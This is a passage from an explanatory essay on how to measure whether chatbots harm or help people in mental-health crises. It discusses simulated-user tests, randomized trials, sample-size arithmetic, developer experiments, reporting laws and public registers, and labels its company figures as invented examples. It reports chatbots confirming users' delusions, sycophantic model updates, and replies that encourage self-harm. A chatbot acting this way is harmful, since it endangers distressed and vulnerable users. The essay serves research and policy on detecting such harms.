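All of these extracts came from people with delusions, so the test can't separate the effect of a delusion from the effect of distress. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison to separate the two. They used 40 case reports to create 30 fictional users, and a language model played each user in two equally distressed versions, only one of them delusional. Across 4,200 conversations, six chatbots recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some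 were far less likely to direct the delusional user to help, by a factor of up to 4.5.

In the delusional version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Instructing a chatbot to look for delusions and advising it how to respond reduced these confirmations, but instructing it to assess the user's distress before replying did not.

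Percentages from these tests, like the scores from OpenAI's own tests, are not rates for ordinary users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) expanded 18 reported cases into 2,160 scenarios. A language model, rating each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, judged that 37% of the classified replies made the situation worse.

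A developer could build the same kind of test from rescue reports. Before retiring a model, it could get users' permission to use conversations they credit with saving their lives, and have clinicians compare the old model's replies with the new model's.

### Trials with people

To find out how a chatbot's replies affect people, researchers have to assign participants at random to different chatbots or to none. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gave all participants ChatGPT but varied the topics and whether people typed or spoke. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a test of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial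 Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the Therabot trial's main results.

Larger trials followed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues studied a chatbot called Kai. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied an app called Mindsurf.

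| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Voice or text, and different topics | No significant effect of the assigned conditions |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems | 4 weeks of access | No access to Therabot | Among users, depression symptoms fell by 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31% |
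| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 British adults | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI; daily or single use | More attachment, no discernible benefit to psychosocial health |
| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 distressed students in Israel | 12 weeks | Group therapy or a waiting list | Anxiety about 2 points lower, on a 21-point scale, than in either comparison group |
| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 distressed women in Mexico | 6 months | Access six months later | Mental health better by 0.29 standard deviations |

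The participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT far less than the people in most harm reports. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, or roughly 13 hours over the whole trial. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours on his imagined discovery. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists preregistered research questions about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, but none about psychosis or suicide.

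People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonelier people chose to use it more. An early version of the analysis also found that people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than those who typed. That result came from comparing people with equal daily use, even though speaking increased use. Someone who speaks for six minutes a day may differ in other ways from someone who types for six minutes, so adjusting for use can undo the benefit of randomly assigning people to speak or type.

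The Therabot percentages compare users' later condition with their condition at the start of the trial. People often enter a trial when they feel worst, and many would improve without Therabot, so only the difference in improvement between the 106 users and the 104 people without access can be credited to it.

In the Kai trial, group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did. Either the therapy was ineffective or something went wrong with the comparison, so beating group therapy is less impressive than it sounds. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* points out that students rated their own symptoms and that about 35% of each group dropped out by the follow-up. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Such ties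 are common. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of the Flourish app with 486 students. Two of the six researchers work for the app's developer, and a third owns shares in it.

The Mexican trial is stronger evidence because it was long and large, and the researchers had no financial ties to the app. Severe symptoms became up to 27% less common, and women with access to the app were 35% more likely to have recently attended psychotherapy. But the trial's finding of "no evidence of harm" is only weak evidence about suicide, because the researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that omits the standard question about thoughts of death and self-harm.

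Apps built for therapy also differ from the general chatbots described in most of the testimony. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than the questionnaires did, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. Together, the trials make it fairly likely that some chatbots relieve ordinary distress for weeks or months. That makes rescue reports somewhat more believable, but it doesn't show what happens in a suicidal crisis.

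### Why trials leave out people at high risk

Trials often exclude the people most likely to write a rescue or harm report. A copy of the Therabot trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, lists three exclusions: current treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder and active psychosis.

Researchers have good reasons for such exclusions. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to give informed consent, and few ethics committees would let researchers put a suicidal person on a waiting list. Researchers who learn that a participant is in danger also have to step in, which changes the outcome they are trying to measure. Even with its exclusions, staff in the Therabot trial had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns and correct 13 of the chatbot's replies. The trial therefore tested Therabot under supervision that people using an ordinary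 chatbot don't have.

A trial can include people at risk. About half the smokers in the EAGLES trial of varenicline had a history of psychiatric illness. A chatbot trial could give all participants a crisis contact and regular calls from a clinician, so that nobody goes without help, then randomly assign them to one of two versions. But the calls would probably prevent some suicide attempts in both groups, so the trial would need even more people to detect a difference between the versions.

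### Seven million participants

Suppose that a safeguard lowers the suicide rate among a chatbot's users from 10 to 8 per 100,000 a year. A trial would compare users who have the safeguard with users who don't. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

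where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% and 80% standards. For rates this low, 1 − p is practically 1, so

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.00010 + 0.00008) / 0.00002² ≈ 3,500,000

The trial would need about 7 million people for a year. Researchers would expect roughly 350 suicides in one group and 280 in the other.

Existing trials are much smaller than this. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, includes an analysis of 18 trials with a total of 3,477 participants. Most lasted four to eight weeks. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, one would expect about 0.05 suicides among all the participants in eight weeks.

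The maker of the invented chatbot has enough users for a larger trial, although it would also have to match accounts to death records. Even if it randomly divided all 100 million users into two equal groups and followed them for a year, it could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 6%, from 10 deaths per 100,000 users to roughly 9.4. A safeguard that would save 300 lives a year across all its users would probably go undetected.

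### Outcomes that happen more often

Researchers can make a trial smaller by measuring an outcome more common than death. The table assumes that the safeguard reduces each outcome by a fifth and that there are 20 suicide attempts for every suicide.

| Outcome | Yearly rate without the safeguard | Yearly rate with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 10 per 100,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million |
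| Suicide attempt | 200 per 100,000 | 160 per 100,000 | 176,000 |
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 5,000 per 100,000 | 4,000 per 100,000 | 6,700 |

A trial that measures suicidal thoughts is feasible, but most people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide. A safeguard could comfort many people with passing thoughts and do nothing for the few who are close to acting. It could also reduce suicidal thoughts in most users while making a small group worse. In either case, the trial would show a benefit even if deaths stayed the same or rose. Attempts are a closer proxy for deaths, though a safeguard that prevented only the least dangerous attempts would still save few lives.

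The measurement can also be wrong. If a chatbot responds to every mention of suicide with the same hotline message, some users will stop mentioning it. The company would then log fewer suicidal conversations, and the safeguard would look like a success. Researchers could partly solve this by asking users in both groups the same questions outside the chatbot.

How much people enjoy or use a chatbot is a worse substitute. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding one, and the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet the relationship-seeking AI made people sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible improvement in psychosocial health. In the Mexican trial, by contrast, fewer than 10% of women still used Mindsurf after six months,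 but the benefits persisted.

It makes sense for a single study to measure what the chatbot wrote, whether the person contacted someone, how they felt a week later, and whether they attempted suicide. If only the replies improve, the company does not yet have evidence that users are safer.

### Experiments a developer can run

Companies already change their chatbots all the time, and a few changes in procedure would make those changes informative.

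**Staged rollout of a safeguard.** Suppose the invented company wants to connect users who describe a suicide plan with a human counsellor, but can at first hire enough counsellors for only a tenth of its users. It could choose that tenth at random and add another random tenth each month. Every month, it would compare users who had the service with those still waiting. Unlike in a country-by-country launch, news stories and holidays would affect both groups alike.

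The main threat to the comparison is that the service changes what the company can see. Some users may leave for another chatbot because they don't want a human involved, and their later crises would not appear in the logs. The company should therefore count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who left, and contact both groups in the same way. It would be wrong to delay a safeguard that the company could already give everyone and had good reason to think works. The company should also decide in advance what early result would end the comparison.

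A company can randomly delay a model update for some users, giving it to them a few weeks after everyone else, and compare the two groups in the meantime. Angelucci and colleagues did this with access to an app, giving it to half of the women in their study at once and to the rest after six months. They also randomly ended some women's access after three months. Women who kept access for six months used the app 39% more than those who lost it after three, but gained no additional benefit.

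Chatbot users would usually notice which model they had, and those who loved the old one might report feeling worse merely because they expected to. Delaying the replacement for a few weeks would also miss harms that take months to develop. Delay is indefensible when the old version has a known dangerous fault, so OpenAI should not have kept some users on its overly flattering April 2025 update for comparison.

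**Before and after a retirement or an outage.** When a company retires a model, it can compare the same users before and after. It also needs similar users of other models, because something else may have changed that week. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 version B users describe suicidal plans in the week before its retirement and 190 in the week after. Among similar users of other versions, the figure goes from 150 to 165. The increase associated with the retirement is

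(190 − 150) − (165 − 150) = 25 per 100,000

An announced retirement is a poor experiment because people may grieve, protest or leave weeks beforehand. The extra 25 might be in greater danger, or writing more openly about their distress in the hope of getting version B back. The surrounding models may also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared results from the same GPT-5 API endpoint two months apart. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful, and by October the ratio had reversed.

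An outage comes without warning, so nobody can campaign against it in advance. But the chatbot records nothing while it is down, so researchers would need other data, such as the number of calls to crisis lines each hour. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users in distress after outages and changes to companion services. Researchers can use these reports to decide what to measure, but not to determine how many users were unaffected or relieved.

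No company should cut off dependent users to study their reaction, but researchers can ask volunteers to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely and spent more time with other people. The difference in loneliness was small, and it persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result can't be applied to someone who relies on an AI companion to get through the night. Such a person might also be less willing to volunteer.

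**Comparing reported cases with matched users.** For an outcome too rare for any trial, researchers can start with the cases and look backwards, as they did with the infants who had a bowel obstruction after RotaShield. The invented company could match each of its 60 harm reports with four users of the same age, sex and country who had also discussed suicidal plans that month but were not known to have attempted suicide. It would then check whether the chatbot had encouraged self-harm in the preceding week:

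| Invented example | Encouraging reply | No such reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60 reported cases | 24 | 36 |
| 240 matched users | 24 | 216 |

odds ratio = (24 × 216) / (36 × 24) = 6

If we ignore the matching, the odds of an encouraging reply are six times as high among the cases as among the controls. But the same result would appear if such replies had no effect and families who found one were six times as likely to complain. The company can avoid this problem by finding its cases through a source other than complaints, such as hospital records of suicide attempts, before opening the logs. The comparison could still mislead if people in greater danger write things that draw worse replies.

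Following a group of users over time also avoids relying on complaints, but many people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't return. If those who had become most unwell were the least likely to reply, and nothing in the first survey predicted this, no correction could fully account for their absence.

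Matched comparisons also raise a privacy problem, because the 240 matched users never complained and may not want anyone to read what they wrote about suicide. The company could ask for permission when people sign up and have a trusted outside body do the matching. Users would also need a way to decide in advance whether their conversations may be studied after they die.

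## Combining the evidence and deciding when to act

The comparison between the invented chatbot's 60 harm reports and 240 matched users gives the maker something that reports alone can't, an estimate of how many of the attempts the chatbot caused. With that share and a reporting rate, the maker can turn its count of reports into a rate of harm:

rate of caused harm = (reports × share truly caused by the AI) / (exposure × reporting rate)

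Suppose that, before any follow-up, the maker can say only that the chatbot caused between 10% and 60% of the 60 reported attempts, and that people report between 1% and 20% of such cases:

lowest: (60 × 0.10) / (100 million × 0.20) = 0.3 per million users

highest: (60 × 0.60) / (100 million × 0.01) = 36 per million users

The estimate ranges from 30 to 3,600 caused attempts a year. Uncertainty about the reporting rate contributes a factor of 20 to this range, and uncertainty about the share of attempts that the system caused contributes a factor of 6. Chance variation in the count matters much less, since 60 reports in a year could plausibly come from a long-run average of about 46 to 77. The maker would therefore learn more from measuring the reporting rate than from finding a few extra reports.

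Under the same assumptions, the 400 rescue reports imply 2 to 240 prevented attempts per million users. The two ranges overlap, so the maker can't yet tell whether its chatbot prevents more attempts than it causes.

### Narrowing the range

In the matched comparison, 24 of the 60 people had received a reply that encouraged self-harm, and the odds ratio was 6. If the replies caused the whole excess, about 4 of those 24 attempts would have happened anyway, leaving 20, or 33% of the 60, attributable to the replies. Interviews can correct this figure, for instance if a sister remembers that the attempt came before the conversation. Suppose the maker settles on 20% to 40%. The comparison misses harm caused in other ways, such as a chatbot talking someone out of seeing a doctor. It would overstate the share if families who found a reply encouraging self-harm were more likely to complain.

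To measure the reporting rate, the maker can audit a random sample of users. Suppose that 1 million users discussed suicidal plans during the year, and that it contacts 25,000 of them. It finds 35 who attempted suicide within 24 hours of a conversation and blame the chatbot:

cases among all 1 million: 35 × 40 = 1,400

reporting rate: 60 / 1,400 ≈ 4.3%

Allowing for chance variation in the 35 cases, the reporting rate is between about 3% and 6%. Careless answers in the audit could easily outnumber the 35 true cases, so staff would have to follow up every positive answer. The maker would also need death records for users who had died, and some of the people in the worst condition wouldn't reply.

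With both ranges narrowed, the estimate becomes:

lowest: (60 × 0.20) / (100 million × 0.06) = 2 per million users

highest: (60 × 0.40) / (100 million × 0.03) = 8 per million users

The maker now estimates that the system causes 200 to 800 attempts a year. This estimate hardly depends on how many people volunteered a report. If only 30 had written in, the audit would have found a reporting rate half as high, and the estimate would have been the same. The reports were useful because they gave the maker a reason to audit this outcome. In later years, the maker could also use the audited reporting rate to estimate the total from new reports, provided that no lawsuit or campaign had changed that rate.

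A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible values instead of using only the lowest and highest. The analyst begins with a prior, a judgement made before seeing the new evidence of how plausible each value is for the caused share and the reporting rate. The analyst then gives more weight to values that would have made the audit's 35 cases more likely. The ends of the estimated range also count for less, because they require both unknowns to be extreme at once. In the original calculation, an analyst who gave every doubling within each unknown's range the same probability would put 90% of the probability between about 0.6 and 17 per million, compared with the full range of 0.3 to 36.

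The method makes it easy to add evidence from trials or laboratory tests, but also to count the same evidence twice. If the clinicians who judged the cases had already seen the matched comparison, their judgements are not independent of it. A prior borrowed from drug safety could also determine the result when there is little data on chatbots. Analysts should therefore publish the result under both a sceptical prior and one that gives harm a higher probability. If the two results support different actions, the company needs more data.

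### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a cheaper way to estimate the reporting rate. Biologists devised it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For the invented chatbot, the second catch could be a list kept by hospitals. Suppose that hospitals record 70 suicide attempts that patients or relatives blame on the chatbot, and that 3 of these are also among the 60 reports to the company. The company then heard about 3 of the hospitals' 70 cases, or 4.3%. If it heard about the same share of all cases, the total is

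60 × 70 / 3 = 1,400

The two lists together contain 127 different people, so about 1,270 would be on neither. (The match with the audit is built into the example. In real data, a large disagreement between the two methods would be a reason to distrust at least one of them.)

With only three people on both lists, the estimate is fragile. A fourth match would lower it to 1,050, and one fewer would raise it to 2,100. It also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Families who complain to a company may also be the ones who mention the chatbot to a doctor. If that doubled the overlap to six, the estimate would fall to 700, half the true number. The estimate would be too high if the company hears mostly from Americans and the hospitals are in France, or if staff fail to recognise the same person under a pseudonym.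 Deaths that nobody connected with the chatbot could not appear on either list, so the method can't estimate their number.

A third list, perhaps from a support group, would let analysts check whether any two of the lists overlap suspiciously often. Researchers in France used the method to estimate how few drug-induced kidney injuries reach the national database. Kidney doctors routinely record which drugs a patient takes, which gave these researchers an advantage that chatbot researchers lack.

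### A programme for a developer

A developer could collect most of the data for these calculations far more easily than anyone else. It could start with one address where anyone, including relatives and former users without an account, can report grave outcomes, good or bad. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that a first report include only what the writer can reasonably provide, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. They also recommend numbering each report so that staff can add information later. Of the 11 developers whose published safety frameworks they surveyed, six explicitly mention channels for reporting problems. Anthropic, for example, gives an email address for safety issues, and Microsoft requires its product teams to collect and sort user feedback. A published address doesn't guarantee that anyone with relevant training reads the messages, as Allan Brooks found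 when he wrote to OpenAI.

Clinical review would cost little compared with the rest of the company's work. The hypothetical chatbot's 460 life-or-death reports come to about nine a week, and a clinician could read each within two days. The reviewer's most urgent task is to find out whether the person is still in danger, before grading the chatbot's role. Finding those nine reports among all the other messages is harder, and the search has to include messages that praise the chatbot. OpenAI has consulted clinicians about how its models should respond to distress, but no developer is known to have clinicians review users' reports one by one.

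If the writer consents, staff should save the conversation and the memory, hidden instructions and model version behind it before they are routinely deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and system documentation and share them with investigators on request. The documentation matters because the fault may lie in training, which a transcript would not reveal. After investigating its overly flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

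Researchers can already link testimony to logs without a developer's help. For their study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues let volunteers upload their own logs through a survey, and the Human Line Project shared others with its members' consent after removing identifying details. But this yielded only 19 usable sets of logs. The researchers had to leave out some that were in other languages or in formats such as image files. These would be minor obstacles for the company that holds the originals.

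Developers have also done parts of the audit. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations and OpenAI's weekly estimates both used ordinary traffic instead of volunteers, but neither followed users after the conversation. No developer is known to have published its reporting rate for any grave outcome. OpenAI's trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared ways of using ChatGPT, not safeguards. A developer could plan a staged rollout for its next safeguard and publish the plan before launch.

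Outsiders need access to check any of this. Vetted researchers could run their analyses on the company's own computers and take away only totals. Every quarter, the company could publish the number of rescue and harm reports for each model version, alongside the number of users. Most parts of the programme already exist in some form at some company, but no company is publicly known to combine them.

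### How much evidence an action needs

How sure a company should be before acting depends on what the action would cost if the signal turned out to be false. Let p be the probability that the signal is true, B the harm that the action would prevent in that case, and C the harm that the action does either way. Acting is worthwhile if

p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose that the maker suspects version B of causing suicide attempts and is considering two responses:

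| Action (invented example) | Attempts prevented if the signal is true | Attempts the action leads to | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a human counsellor to anyone who describes a plan | 100 | 5 | Above 5% |
| Withdraw version B | 250 | 150 | Above 60% |

The 150 is the number of people whom version B would have kept from an attempt but its replacement would not. If the maker thinks there is a 30% chance that the signal is true, it should offer the counsellor but keep the model. Someone who considers causing an attempt twice as bad as failing to prevent one would double the benefit of withdrawal, and the probability needed to justify it would fall to 30%. So two people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

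A company can remove a useless safeguard a week after introducing it. It can also restore a withdrawn model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025, but that doesn't undo whatever happened to users in between. Even reversible safeguards can do harm, though. AB 1988, a bill that the California Legislature considered in 2026, would require a companion chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. This could save lives if a moderator answers within a minute, but a wait until morning would cut people off when some of them have nobody else to talk to. A company could test a pause like this on a small random group, with moderators already on duty, before applying it to everyone.

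Companies also have options between adding a safeguard and withdrawing a model entirely. They can close the model to new users while existing ones keep it, or restrict it only for the group at greatest risk, as Character.AI did when it announced an end to open-ended roleplay for users under 18. They can also give people more time to prepare. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT 15 days in advance, and many people wait longer than that for a therapy appointment.

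One reason to act early is that harm continues while evidence accumulates. If the invented chatbot causes 200 to 800 attempts a year, each month of delay allows another 17 to 67. Certainty may also never come, because a conclusive trial could need millions of participants and the model may be retired before the trial ends. Companies profit from continued use, so they will tend to be late in judging the evidence sufficient.

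Acting early on a false signal also harms people, but they are harder to identify. Varenicline's boxed warning, for example, may have deterred some smokers from an effective treatment. Users who lose a chatbot they trust may move to one with weaker safeguards, or stop confiding in chatbots altogether. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves society exposed to serious risks. It describes California's approach as passing laws that generate evidence for later ones.

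A chatbot's maker usually has options between doing nothing and removing the product, which makes the dilemma less severe. It can set rules for when to act before the year's reports arrive. One log in which the chatbot encouraged suicide would justify re-running the conversation and repairing the fault, whether or not the reply caused a suicide attempt. Several similar cases would justify a temporary safeguard with a review date. Withdrawal would require an audit and a comparison with the replacement, including how well the replacement handles the kinds of conversation that people credit with saving their lives. But if the maker can't repair a severe fault, it should switch to the earlier version at once and study the effects afterwards.

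### Complaints about driver-assistance software

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already responds to complaints in steps like these. It runs a portal for reporting vehicle defects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists this portal among the precedents for reporting on AI. Owners can enter their vehicle identification number, which identifies the exact model for investigators. Chatbot complaints rarely include a comparable identifier.

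A regulator can reasonably act on fewer reports when the events are more dangerous. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked suddenly for no apparent reason while driver-assistance software was on. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, or one for every 1,200 of the roughly 416,000 cars it was investigating, and knew of no crashes or injuries. In October 2025 it opened another, into about 2.9 million Teslas whose software had allegedly broken traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights. It had only 58 reports from owners, the news and Tesla itself, or one for every 50,000 cars, but they included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

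NHTSA opened both investigations without proof that the software was at fault, and opening them took no cars off the road. The investigations allowed the agency to demand data from the manufacturer. Outsiders who receive a complaint about a chatbot lack that kind of data. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes while driver-assistance software is in use, so it doesn't depend only on reports from owners.

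In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars by sending them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Owners kept their cars and could still use Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked, because some updated cars had crashed. Chatbot developers should also plan to check whether each safeguard works after they release it.

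The comparison has limits. The Autopilot investigation took more than two years to produce a recall, longer than GPT-4o was in ChatGPT. Car crashes also leave wreckage and police reports, while a suicide may leave nothing that points to a chatbot. And drivers have little reason to tell NHTSA about a crash the software prevented, so the complaints it receives are as one-sided as those of a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

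### What companies must report by law

Few of the current laws would require a company to report a suicide that a family blames on its chatbot. The table shows the state of the law in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What companies must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models; postponed to December 2027 for many high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | The EU's AI Office or national authorities |
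| California, SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 243 | In force; yearly reports start in July 2027 | Number of referrals to crisis services, and safety protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents", within 72 hours | A new state office for AI |

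The EU's definition is the broadest, covering any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the Act gives providers 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, counted from the day they become aware of the serious incident. They must report sooner if they establish a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and for a death, suspecting a link is enough. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a chatbot company that never investigates a family's complaint could argue that it was never aware of one.

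Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the amendments, the AI Office also supervises systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, which would include ChatGPT, and receives those providers' serious incident reports. Makers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) overstate the problem in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* when they say the Act leaves commercial chatbots unregulated. They also object that the Act overlooks mental health when it sorts systems by risk. A general chatbot indeed doesn't become high-risk merely because people use it for emotional support.

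SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition of a critical safety incident that was written with catastrophes in mind. A death counts if it results from the theft of a model, from loss of control over one, or from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If the invented chatbot caused 800 suicide attempts in a year, they would probably not qualify, because they would happen in 800 separate conversations. Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has settled how to count an incident when one model harms many people separately. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* reports other events that the definition left out (Pho, 2026).

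Members of the public can send reports under both laws, but those reports may get little attention. New York's AI office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire in September (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler, 2026). Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws, but California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

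SB 243 is the only one of the four laws in the table written specifically for companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. The state must post the data on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The count will be nearly impossible to interpret without the number of users, and an operator whose software missed every suicidal user would report zero.

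An earlier draft of SB 243 would have been more informative. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide, and to submit to regular independent audits. The number of times a chatbot raised the subject comes much closer to measuring its behaviour than the number of hotline messages it displayed.

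### Proposals for a public register

Bockting and colleagues call for a public register where health professionals, consumers and relatives can report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. Bommasani and colleagues propose a government reporting system for AI in general, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. In November 2026, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The California recommendations are not law, and they concern dangerous models more than individual users' mental health.

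A register would give analysts a database large enough to compare products, and a second list of reports to check against each company's own. People who no longer trust a company, or who worry that it will close their account, could report to the register instead.

A register open to everyone could fill up with trivial complaints. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that overly broad criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to pick out, and advise starting with a small set of tightly defined harms. For chatbots, these could be deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident, however minor, because small harms can add up to a severe one. But small harms are common enough to measure with surveys and random samples of logs, which don't depend on anyone filing a report.

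Reading the reports also costs money. The US government's system for mandatory reports of cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. A register limited to grave outcomes would receive far fewer reports, but a clinician would need to review each one. If a government opens a register without paying for reviewers, reports of suicides will go unread.

Companies might also ignore the duty to report because they fear lawsuits, and compliance is low in some mandatory systems. Aviation has a partial solution. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports for the agency that does. A similar body for AI could hold names and logs securely and publish only coded records. Bommasani and colleagues suggest another incentive, exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. This would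 be a mistake for rare effects, because a test can include thousands of conversations and still miss something that happens to two users in a million. The reports therefore matter most for products that have already passed their tests.

The most serious objection is that people will misuse the numbers. Journalists and lawyers could quote raw counts as if each report were a confirmed case, and the most popular chatbot would look the most dangerous simply because it had the most users. The register could reduce such misuse by publishing the number of users beside every count, and by withholding totals for any product whose maker hadn't supplied that number.

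None of the proposals includes rescues. Drug registers can leave out benefits because companies must demonstrate them in trials before selling a drug, but no chatbot maker has to show that its product prevents suicide. If the register's form had a second box for grave outcomes that the AI helped to prevent, with the same questions and clinical review, officials deciding whether to order a shutdown would at least have some record of the people whom it might harm.
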